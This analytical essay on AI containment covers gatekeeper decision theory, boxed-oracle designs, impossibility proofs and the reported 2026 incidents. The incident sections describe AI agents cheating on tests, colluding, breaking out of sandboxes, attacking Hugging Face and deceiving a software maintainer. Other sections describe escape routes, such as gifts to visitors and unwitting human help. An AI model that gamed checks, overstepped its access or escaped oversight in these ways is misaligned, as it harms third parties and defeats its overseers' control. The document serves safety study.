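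A gatekeeper can be both stubborn and reflective. Hubeny and colleagues measured people's threshold for accepting a claim as true separately from their ability to tell truth from falsehood, and a stubborn gatekeeper is someone whose threshold is too high for the system's claims to meet. In Sultan and colleagues' data, more analytical people were also slightly more inclined to call a headline false. Nothing in this research rules out finding someone who is both hard to fool and slow to accept claims. Finding them with a questionnaire may be difficult, because none of Hubeny and colleagues' 15 traits reliably predicted a person's threshold, so it may be easier for a laboratory to give a good reasoner a rule to follow.

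### When refusing to listen is the better bet

Suppose again that the prior probability of safety is 0.3, the benefit of releasing a safe system is 1 and the harm of releasing an unsafe one is 999. A gatekeeper who refuses to listen keeps every system in and gains nothing. One who listens can at best release every safe system and no unsafe ones, for an expected gain of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3.

Let *f* be the chance that an unsafe system fools the gatekeeper who listens. The expected loss is then 0.7 × *f* × 999, so, as with the inspection discussed earlier, listening is worthwhile only if *f* is below about 1 in 2,300. If the gatekeeper recognises only half of the safe systems, the limit is about 1 in 4,700. The limit is much higher when the stakes are lower. It would be about 1 in 21 if the harm were only nine times the benefit, and 43% if the two were equal.

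No laboratory could measure *f* this precisely. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier, showing with 95% confidence that *f* is below 1 in 2,300 would take about 7,000 failed attempts by unsafe systems of the same ability. A gatekeeper who accepts these stakes therefore has good reason to refuse to listen, even with no idea how the system would fool them.

This doesn't contradict Good's theorem about free evidence, because the theorem covers only agents who will certainly update correctly on what they learn, and this gatekeeper doubts that they will.

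The psychiatrist Scott Alexander described a similar doubt in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, which he reposted in 2019 and which the Tolkien essay cites. He found unorthodox theories of ancient history convincing. Then he read the rebuttals, which convinced him too, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in that field. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, it makes sense to ignore how convincing an argument sounds and keep one's prior belief.

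A rational gatekeeper would also disregard the arguments of a system that could argue equally well for its safety whether or not it was safe. From the outside, this gatekeeper looks like someone who can't follow the argument. Alexander thought many people have this reflex and that it protects them, while clever people who lose it can talk themselves into dangerous beliefs.

The calculation so far assumes that refusing to listen is perfectly safe. Suppose an unsafe system can jailbreak the stubborn gatekeeper with probability *j*. Refusing then beats listening only if *f* exceeds *j* by more than about 1 in 2,300. With *f* at 2% and *j* at 1%, the listener's expected result is about −13.7 and the stubborn gatekeeper's about −7. If the laboratory picked its stubborn gatekeeper for being incurious, and this person was easier to manipulate, *j* might be 3% and the stubborn gatekeeper's expected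 result about −21. Listening can gain at most 0.3, so the comparison depends almost entirely on which gatekeeper an unsafe system is less likely to get past.

All three results are much worse than zero, so at these stakes the laboratory should give neither kind of gatekeeper the power to release the system, unless the system's answers are worth more than the expected loss.

### Deciding before the conversation starts

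In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) gives a general reason why someone might choose to be stubborn. He says that irrationality can take many forms, including inconsistent values, bad calculation and an inability to receive messages, and that some of these help against an opponent who relies on the other person being reasonable. Schelling wrote that it "may be perfectly rational to wish oneself not altogether rational". He had heard that patients in mental hospitals sometimes seem to cultivate an inability to hear or understand, which makes them harder to threaten. A person facing extortion could get similar protection by breaking the hand they use to sign cheques.

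Schelling had developed the idea in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which argues that greater intelligence or debating skill is not always an advantage in a negotiation. A sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is, but can solve this by giving up the freedom to concede. For example, a time lock on a bank vault stops the manager from opening it early, so a robber who knows about the lock gains nothing by threatening the manager. Similarly, some trucks carried signs saying that the driver didn't control the alarm and lock.

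Such a device has to be in place before the threat arrives, since pretending to be deaf after hearing it doesn't help. Most of Schelling's devices also work only if the opponent knows about them, because they are meant to deter the threat. A gatekeeper's refusal to consider arguments works even if the system doesn't know about it, but telling the system may still be useful because it would then have less reason to argue.

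Gatekeepers need a way to commit in advance because their preferences may change during the conversation. Schelling's lecture *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command* discusses people who know they will later do something they don't want to do now, such as panic or go on a spending binge. They would choose differently if they could make the final decision in advance. A gatekeeper who privately resolves to keep the lock closed hasn't made a final decision, because they can still open it. A laboratory can make that decision for them by removing their ability to open the lock.

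Argument can also undermine a private resolution. Schelling describes using casuistry to release an opponent from a commitment, by showing that it doesn't apply or that its terms are ambiguous. A gatekeeper who has promised never to release a dangerous system might hear a clever argument that this system isn't dangerous. A promise never to release any system leaves less to interpret. Schelling thinks a convincing commitment usually rests on a principle, because an opponent can always ask why an exact figure couldn't be slightly different. By that standard, "never" is easier to defend than "not below 99.9%".

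Handing the decision to someone else has a similar weakness. In Schelling's example, a house buyer bets a third party that he won't pay more than a certain price, but the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. Likewise, a rule that a manager can waive is only as firm as the manager. Schelling suggests making third parties hard to reach, and notes that rotating watchmen, or assigning them in random pairs, makes them harder to bribe and protects them from threats. Rotation would also give a contained system less time to learn about any one gatekeeper, but the system would meet more gatekeepers, and some might be weaker.

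### The cost of never being convinced

A gatekeeper who can never be convinced will never release any system, even a safe one. With a prior of 0.3, this gives up an expected gain of at most 0.3, which is small compared with the losses it prevents. But the forgone gain grows as developers get better at building safe systems. If 99.95% of systems were safe, a rational gatekeeper with a release threshold of 99.9% would release them without any conversation. A gatekeeper who had sworn never to release anything would keep them all contained, even though each release would do more good than harm on average.

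A stubborn gatekeeper, as defined here, ignores only what the contained system says. They could still act on evidence from elsewhere, such as tests the system can't influence or an order from people who have never spoken to it. This makes it possible to release a safe system, but it moves the risk of being fooled to whoever runs the tests or gives the order. At the stakes above, they too would have to approve fewer than about one unsafe system in 2,300. The laboratory would also need to decide what evidence is sufficient before the system can suggest an answer.

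## How a confined system can get out without persuading its gatekeeper

In June 2001 Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of Wikipedia, told the SL4 mailing list that if he visited a boxed superintelligence that might not be friendly, he would go in for 30 minutes with a gun and no key. Carl Feynman, another subscriber, replied that keeping a system in a box is easy if nobody ever means to let it out, but that an effective jail must also be able to release its inmate, so someone has to decide when. He then told a story in which the system gets out even though everyone is suspicious of it.

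In Feynman's story the system only helps its visitors and never asks to leave. The first visitor gets stock tips that make him a billionaire, and the second gets advice that reconciles her with her estranged husband. The third gets a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, at the time a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The fourth gets spiritual insights that start a mass movement, and the fifth gets the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia.

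The visitors ask the gatekeeper to let the system out, so the system doesn't have to. The billionaire offers five billion dollars if it can run a mutual fund, and the wife wants it to counsel other couples by telephone. The spiritual leader's followers plan a vigil on the gatekeeper's lawn. The pharmacologist wants to give it a brain scanner and a chemistry lab so that it can cure other illnesses. Feynman asked whether the board of directors, the government or the system administrator who walked off with a backup tape would also refuse, even if the gatekeeper refused them all. Once the system is out, it has money, a worldwide reputation and an organised following, and nobody can stop it if it turns out not to be nice after all.

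Feynman left "spooky mental control" out of the story because some readers doubted it was possible. The system doesn't need mental control to get out, nor does it need to win an argument with the gatekeeper. A stubborn gatekeeper ignores what the system says, but the pressure comes from other people, some of whom can replace the gatekeeper.

The gifts also change the calculation for a rational gatekeeper. When an unsafe release did 999 times as much harm as a safe one did good, the release threshold was 0.999. If the gifts convince people that a safe release would do a hundred times more good than they thought, the threshold falls to 999/1,099, or about 0.91. Yet the gifts are little evidence of safety, because an unsafe system that wanted to get out would give them too. A careful gatekeeper would also raise the estimate of harm, since a system this capable could do more of it, and that pushes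 the threshold back up. The billionaire has less reason to consider the added harm, because he would keep most of his profit and share the risk with everyone else.

Institutions sometimes resist this kind of pressure. Drug regulators regularly withhold medicines from patients who are begging for them. But they also give in. In October 1988 AIDS activists besieged the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration, and within weeks the agency announced faster approval for drugs against life-threatening illnesses. A developer could weaken the pressure by choosing visitors who can't profit from what they learn, though a company that sells the system's answers also profits from them.

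### Why useful answers are a way out

Feynman's visitors could see what they were getting. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers help that people can't understand. It imagines an AI that is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice, whose employers hope to get miraculous new technology through her. To build something no human could have designed, Alice will almost certainly have to do many things whose purpose she doesn't fully understand. The AI can then act in the physical world through her.

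Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Alice may be immune to every form of persuasion and still assemble a device that does more than she knows. In this report's terms, the result would be a breakout with unwitting human help. Developers could prevent it by burying the computers in a dozen metres of concrete, but then they would get no technology from the AI. Readers often take this argument for the claim that a clever enough AI could manipulate even a paranoid gatekeeper. Yudkowsky and Soares think it probably could, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

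The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) that creating AI inside a truly leakproof simulated world is impossible, or at least pointless. A system is of no use or interest to people unless it affects them. They have to at least observe it, and observing it lets some information out. Chalmers still thought that keepers could reduce the danger by controlling what passes in each direction, especially what the system learns about the outside world.

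These arguments establish a trade-off between safety and usefulness, but they don't show how steep it is. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the two large prime factors of a number can take years, while multiplying them to check the answer takes a moment. Alice could accept such an answer with little risk, because she can understand the check without understanding how the AI found the factors.

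A new drug or machine is much harder to check. Alice can test whether it does what she wanted, but she can't test for effects she hasn't thought of. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the job to inspecting a machine built by aliens who have a strong incentive to trick you. Unfortunately, such inventions are a large part of what people want from a superintelligence.

### Oracles with restricted answers

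In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke looked for an oracle that would be both useful and safe. They assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, values escape above everything else, and always has at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it. The last assumption grants what Person1 disputed in Yudkowsky's dialogue, that some words would get the system released. But they also assumed that the box is otherwise perfect, so the oracle can affect the world only through its answers.

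Their first design, the counterfactual oracle, earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads. Each time people ask it a question, a random process decides whether to hide the answer. Usually the answer isn't hidden. The keepers then switch the oracle off with a reward of zero and read what it wrote. Occasionally the answer stays hidden, and an automatic system waits to see what really happens and scores the oracle's accuracy. The reward is

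*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I* is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 if it isn't, and *S* measures how close the answer *o* comes to the true value *F*.

The oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because it can earn a reward only when its answer is hidden from them. It doesn't know in advance whether an answer will be hidden, so its best policy is to answer every question as accurately as it can.

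The score has to reward honest estimates, as the negative of the squared error does. Suppose the oracle assigns equal probability to a company's profit being 4 or 8. If it answers 6, it will be off by 2 either way, for an average penalty of 4. If it answers 8, the penalty is equally likely to be 0 or 16, for an average penalty of 8, so the honest estimate of 6 is the better answer.

To illustrate the design, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For example, if a company would have made 6 and people read a forecast of 6, it made 7.8. During training, the error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on those people read.

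That remaining error is a tradeoff for safety. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of published forecasts would have learned to predict 10.5 for the same company, because publishing 10.5 makes it come true (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). It would then be influencing the outcome it was supposed to predict. The counterfactual oracle instead predicts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, so readers have to work out for themselves how reading it changes the outcome.

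The design also restricts what people can ask, because someone has to be able to score the hidden answers without reading them. A question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if doctors will test the treatment even when the answer is hidden. The keepers also must not put the same question to a second oracle after the first answer stays hidden. If the first oracle expected them to, it might describe a world in which people act on the second oracle's answer, and that answer could be manipulative.

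The second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose its answers from a fixed list, and someone reads every answer. A choice between two equally likely options conveys one bit, so a choice among 1,024 equally likely answers conveys 10 bits per question, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That is about two characters of English text, so the thousand-character plea considered earlier would take roughly 500 questions.

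Somebody has to make sure every answer on the list is safe, and checking a sample isn't enough. Suppose each answer has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of leading to a release in some way the keepers missed. A list of 1,024 answers has about a 64% chance of containing at least one such answer, and an oracle trying to get out would pick it. With 32 answers, the chance is about 3%.

A developer who combines short lists of safe answers to avoid using a long list can still let a dangerous message through. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the keepers trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so they ask two oracles for 5 bits each. Each half comes from a safe list, but the halves can combine into any of 1,024 messages that nobody has checked, and the oracles could cooperate to deliver a dangerous one. The method is safe only if the keepers can verify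 and reward the first half before they ask for the second. For the same reason, a single oracle must care only about its reward for the current question. Otherwise, it might spread a dangerous message over several answers.

People can still ask a low-bandwidth oracle subtle questions. For example, they could give it a list of research projects and ask which is the most promising. To score the answer, they fund the oracle's choice and another project chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. An adviser that reliably picked the best of 1,024 projects would be very valuable. Questions are riskier when giving an answer can make it true, as when an oracle names a share and investors rush to buy it.

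The keepers lose the oracle's inventions, because people have to write the list and the oracle can only choose among their ideas. A protein is a chain of up to 20 kinds of amino acid, and specifying a new one 100 amino acids long takes about 432 bits, or 44 answers from lists of 1,024. The keepers couldn't verify each answer before asking for the next, because no laboratory can test the first tenth of a protein separately. The pill for schizophrenia in Feynman's story would have to come from a less restricted system.

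Both designs therefore weaken the claim that a safe AI must be useless, though they offer much less than developers want. They also depend on the AI pursuing exactly the reward its designers defined. If training gave the AI some other goal, such as escaping, a zero reward for answers that people read wouldn't discourage it from manipulating them, although the restricted list would still limit what it could say.

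### How developers use their systems in practice

Companies connect their AI systems to the internet, let them run code, and give them access to people's email, photos and calendars, because a system with more access makes more money. People can't monitor all the interactions because there are far too many. Fifteen years ago, Yudkowsky and Soares recall, sceptics told them that nobody would be foolish enough to give a powerful AI much freedom and that its builders would surely keep it in a box with suspicious gatekeepers, an idea the two now call "quaint".

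Competition also discourages caution. *What went wrong*, a CNN report (Gold, 2026), quotes the security researcher Justin Cappos as saying that companies have a strong incentive to leave out security controls unless their competitors have them too. A company whose system could give only 10 bits of output per question would lose customers to one whose system could write their software.

The enclosures developers build for testing are usually sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that run a model's code. They fall far short of the sealed room Brian Atkins imagined in 1998. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, used to audit the security of systems in nuclear plants, which are often physically disconnected from the internet. She told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that nuclear plants and technology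 companies have very different ideas of what is safe.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models broke out of one of these enclosures and into another company's computers. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an unusually automated attack had compromised its systems. It had already reported the attack to the police but did not know who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had broken in during an internal test of their ability to attack software.

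The test covered GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Both ran with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure their full capabilities. OpenAI had intended to keep the models off the internet, in what it called a highly isolated environment with only limited network access. It had also intended that the agents, which were separate running copies of the models, would work independently of one another.

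The agents reached the internet and communicated across separate tests. They gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also used four accounts on four other services. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI capabilities and risks, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had collaborated and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

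The harm was limited. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its account of 26 August, reports no effect on its customers' data or its products, although some agents had copied private test data into a public dataset. Booth points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader didn't check this, so days of further intrusion did not raise their scores.

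No human gatekeeper agreed to any of this. The closest thing to persuasion happened between agents. One agent stopped because it thought an action against Hugging Face was unauthorised, then continued after another agent approved the action without the authority to do so. Other agents refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. An internal team noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. In early July, the people handling a related security problem fixed what they had found and let testing resume, without realising how much the agents had been communicating. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also reports that the company missed warning signs for weeks.

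Some of OpenAI's best safeguards weren't running either. The company had a system that monitored its models' written reasoning, but hadn't used it on these tests. The version of that system running in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT customers get.

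OpenAI shut down the research model and restricted access to it. It tightened the isolation of its test environments and now requires monitoring of reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. It paused reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks, for the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold at the end of August. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic also reported slowing this kind of training to improve safety.

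### Tests that were connected all along

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test connected to the real internet, so Claude didn't have to break out of confinement to reach those systems.

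The mistakes were also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found no other cases as serious.

In another case, the testers deliberately gave the system internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, set Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the most severe run, the model submitted malicious code to a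 real software project and used deception to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept it, and AISI found no real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes AISI as admitting that its own design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

Like a gatekeeper, the maintainer could accept or refuse what an AI wanted. But Mythos 5 wasn't asking to be released and already had internet access. This single refusal is mildly encouraging, though the model was far from a superintelligence and the maintainer only had to turn down bad code, which maintainers do all the time.

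People disagreed about how much to blame the configuration. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents in its own tests were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from this position, according to a list of criticisms reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly. The faulty enclosure gave these models the opportunity to attack, but it doesn't explain why they did.

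### What the failures imply for more capable minds

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, asked Booth what to expect of much more powerful models if people can't contain one at this level. The answer depends on why containment failed. If the enclosure was poor, a better one might have held the same model, but if it was good, a more capable model would probably get out of an even better one.

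In the OpenAI incident, the models used flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's makers had known about, but the company had also allowed a network connection into a supposedly isolated environment, left its monitoring off and failed to follow up on warnings. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that stricter isolation might mean flying engineers out to a data centre to work on the machines directly. Nobody has reported a current model getting out of an enclosure like that, so the 2026 failures are little evidence of whether a superintelligence could.

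They are better evidence about the people who would build its enclosure. Suppose a developer sets up 1,000 test environments a year and makes a serious mistake in one out of every 500. The chance that all 1,000 are sealed is then about 14%. Most of these mistakes may do no harm while the systems inside are weak or have no reason to look for them. A more capable system would be better at finding them, and the developer wouldn't necessarily make fewer. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company always tries to patch escapes but can't patch everything "that a creative AI can do."

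The incidents also fit Bostrom's argument about shared intermediate goals, which bears on whether a contained system would want to get out. OpenAI's agents had a narrow goal, passing a test, and it led some of them to attack another company. Some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access that might be useful to the group. They didn't need to resent being confined or value freedom for its own sake to do any of this.

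The 2026 incidents provide almost no evidence about persuasion. OpenAI's agents bypassed the people responsible for containing them, and nobody was watching closely enough to need persuading. If developers closed the technical ways out, the gatekeeper would matter again, but the incidents don't show how well a person would resist persuasion by a far more capable mind.

The best outside judgement of the systems that existed in July 2026 was fairly reassuring, but the reason for it may not last. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. The previous rating was "very low", as a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out. Anthropic's case begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed.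 Anthropic's report lists as one limitation that capabilities could change suddenly as models get bigger.

METR published its assessment of that case in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

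A risk that is low because a model can't do much will rise as models improve, unless containment or alignment improves too. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, and also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

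## Limits that greater intelligence does not remove

Better engineering might have held the AI models that got out of their test environments in 2026. But *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no engineering could be certain to hold a superintelligence, because that certainty would require solving a problem that no computer can solve. The abstract of the version published in 2021 calls "total containment" impossible in principle. Other researchers are more hopeful about such limits, because a superintelligence can't solve unsolvable problems either.

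### The proof from the halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, running on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can get the answer right every time. If such a program existed, a programmer could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

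Alfonseca and colleagues turn this into a result about harm in three steps:

1. Suppose there is a test that takes any program and input and always gives the right answer about whether running them would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a combined program that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* stops, does something that harms people. Running *T* in isolation hurts nobody, so the combined program does harm exactly when *T* stops.
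3. Apply the harm test to the combined program. The answer also settles whether *T* stops. This works for every *T* and *I*, so the test would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The test therefore can't exist.

For example, *T* might search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Testing the combined program for harm would then require settling Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that no such number exists. A test that worked on every program would have to settle every question of this kind.

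Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. They assume that the machine can run any computer program, that its input may be as complex as the world, and that at least one thing it can do is harmful. Under these assumptions, the control strategy would need the harm test to decide when to stop the machine.

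The proof doesn't depend on intelligence. It applies equally to a laptop, which can also run any program if we ignore the limits of its memory. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without proof that none will start a nuclear war, and that people are still confident for all practical purposes that none will. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory can't settle that question.

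### What the proof leaves open

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people can't fully control advanced AI, but he points out that the proof about harm tests covers only arbitrary programs, meaning that the test has to work on any program it is given. A test that fails on most programs might still work on the one being contained.

Alfonseca and colleagues note that no program can always determine whether an arbitrary program accepts exactly one input. But this can be determined for some ordinary programs. For example, anyone who can read the code of a short password checker can see that it accepts only one password.

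They illustrate how hard prediction can be with the busy beaver contest. Among very simple programs of a given size that eventually stop, the winner is the one that leaves the most marks on its tape. No general method can find the winner for every size. When they wrote, about 40 programs of the five-state size were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge resolved them all and proved that the champion since 1989, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, is the winner.

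The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Yampolskiy quotes, thinks people would have almost no chance of controlling a superintelligent machine that arrived from outer space, but that they can design their own machine with control in mind. Yampolskiy agrees in theory but doubts that this will happen. He estimates that only about 1% of the people at a large machine-learning conference attend its safety workshop. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as everyone else, they would have only about a 9% chance of building the first general AI, so he expects to have to deal with an arbitrary AI rather than one designed for control.

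"Arbitrary" has changed its meaning here. A system built without any thought for safety is still one particular program, and Turing's theorem does not rule out analysing it. The system might be too complicated for anyone to analyse in practice, which would be just as bad for its keepers, but the obstacle would then be its complexity, not the theorem.

The proof also assumes a guard that never passes a harmful program and never blocks a harmless one. Even a simple guard can prevent all harm by blocking every program. A more useful one could let a program act only if it comes with a proof of harmlessness that the guard can check. The theorem implies that any guard that always reaches a decision and never passes a harmful program must also block some harmless ones, but it doesn't imply how many.

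Nor does a guard always have to predict. In the combined program above, it could let *T* run for as long as *T* likes and step in only when the program reaches the harmful part. A sealed room works in a similar way, by limiting what comes out whatever happens inside. The keepers of Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle check every answer on its list beforehand, and don't need to know how the oracle will choose among them. (Judging whether an answer is harmful may still be very hard for the people doing it.)

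The halting problem is solvable in principle for any real computer, because its memory is finite. A program that doesn't stop must eventually return the computer to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. But 300 bits of memory already have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Predicting a superintelligence would therefore be hopeless even without Turing's theorem, and the theorem may not affect keepers who only want to restrict it.

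### Haider's philosophical case

In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider combines the computability proof with several philosophical arguments and concludes that the containment problem is "fundamentally unsolvable". She argues against the possibility of complete control, which she defines as the ability to predict everything an AI will do and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible situation.

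Besides incomputability, she describes four obstacles. Some orders contradict themselves, such as "Disobey this order", and she compares these to the unprovable statements in Gödel's incompleteness theorem. No set of rules captures all of morality, so designers can't write down in advance what an AI should do in every dilemma. An AI may have no motive to follow its rules, and one that can modify itself may remove its willingness to be shut down.

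The remaining obstacle Haider describes comes from Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system can't in general prove that its own proofs are reliable. Her example is Deep Thought 1.0, an AI that acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good. It has to design a more powerful successor, but it can't prove that everything the successor does will be good, because it would have to prove a stronger system reliable from within a weaker one.

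Most of this is a fairly good argument against trusting the AI, but a much weaker one against containing it. A prison can hold inmates even if the guards can't predict their thoughts or don't share their ethics, and a contradictory order doesn't help anyone get through a locked door. Löb's theorem limits what one AI can prove about a stronger one, but it doesn't prevent people from proving things about a simple lock.

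Haider's practical advice is also milder than her title. She recommends imperfect containment, continual monitoring and a small but non-zero error rate. The acceptable rate depends on the stakes. With the figures from earlier examples, it would have to be below about one unsafe system in 2,300.

### Alice, Bob and AIvan

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* (2025), Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND, an American think tank, proposed that people could build reliable safeguards from limits that apply to every mind. These are limits on computation, on what a mind can learn from a signal, and on how it can manipulate physical things. The researchers call their proposal a hypothesis and don't claim that a perfect defence is possible. They want engineers to treat a superintelligence like any other attacker, by specifying what it can do and choosing defences accordingly. They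 mainly want to protect infrastructure from an AI that is already at large, but a laboratory could use the same defences to contain one.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate the idea with Alice and Bob, the traditional names for two people exchanging secret messages. A superintelligence called AIvan wants to read their messages. When AIvan can discover keys stored on their computers, Alice and Bob move the keys offline. As AIvan becomes more capable, up to inventing new physics, they add metal shielding that blocks radio signals, switch to ciphers meant to withstand quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad.

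A one-time pad is a string of random letters as long as the message. With the letters numbered from A = 0 to Z = 25, Alice adds each letter of the pad to the matching letter of the message, starting again from 0 after 25. If the message is HOLD and the pad is XQBM, she sends EEMP. Bob has the same pad and subtracts it to recover HOLD.

AIvan intercepts EEMP and tries every possible pad. XQBM turns it into HOLD, QPIC turns it into OPEN, and each of the 456,976 possible four-letter messages comes from exactly one pad. Since every pad was equally likely, EEMP was equally likely to appear whether the message was HOLD or OPEN. AIvan should therefore multiply its odds between any two messages by 1, so it knows no more about the wording than before.

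Claude Shannon published the proof in 1949. It holds even if the attacker has unlimited time and computing power, so a wider capability gap makes no difference. New physics wouldn't help AIvan either, because the proof uses only the rules of probability.

### What a perfect cipher does not protect

Shannon's proof assumes that the pad is random, secret, and used only once. American codebreakers read some Soviet cables from the 1940s because the Soviets had reused parts of their pads.

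A pad also doesn't prevent tampering. If AIvan guesses that the message is HOLD, it can change EEMP to LFFZ, which Bob will decrypt as OPEN. Alice and Bob can defend against this with a one-time authentication code, which also works against unlimited computing power, apart from a small chance that AIvan guesses a valid code.

Even a correctly used one-time pad needs a machine or a person to do the arithmetic. The LessWrong post *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* describes a leak from the 131-B2, a one-time-pad machine that the US Army and Navy used in the Second World War. In 1943 a Bell Labs researcher noticed that an oscilloscope elsewhere in the laboratory spiked whenever the machine combined a message with its key. Anyone who recorded the spikes could read the message. Engineers failed to stop the leak, and users had to control an area of about 30 metres around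 each machine. The mathematics was correct, but it covered only the encrypted text, not the radio waves the machine emitted.

A laboratory could use one-time pads to stop a contained system from reading its keepers' messages, and could combine them with authentication codes to stop it from forging their orders. But encryption can't make the system's own words safe for a gatekeeper who has to read them.

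The LessWrong post describes a plan to hide those words too, by running the AI itself in encrypted form under a scheme by Min Liang that extends the one-time pad to quantum computers and slows programs down by at most a factor of three. Nobody without the key could then read the AI's output. The author doesn't intend to decrypt it, which would make the AI useless, but thinks a useless superintelligence is better than a free one if somebody is going to run one anyway. Largely because of stories like that of the 131-B2, the author gives such a box only about a 5% chance of holding a superintelligence that wants to get out, even if thousands of cryptographers agreed it was sound.

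### Ciphers that rest on assumptions

One-time pads are rare because people have to share a random key as long as all the messages they will ever send. A few keyholders who can meet in person can manage this, since a one-terabyte drive holds enough key for a billion messages of a thousand characters. But an online shop has no practical way to share such keys with customers who are strangers.

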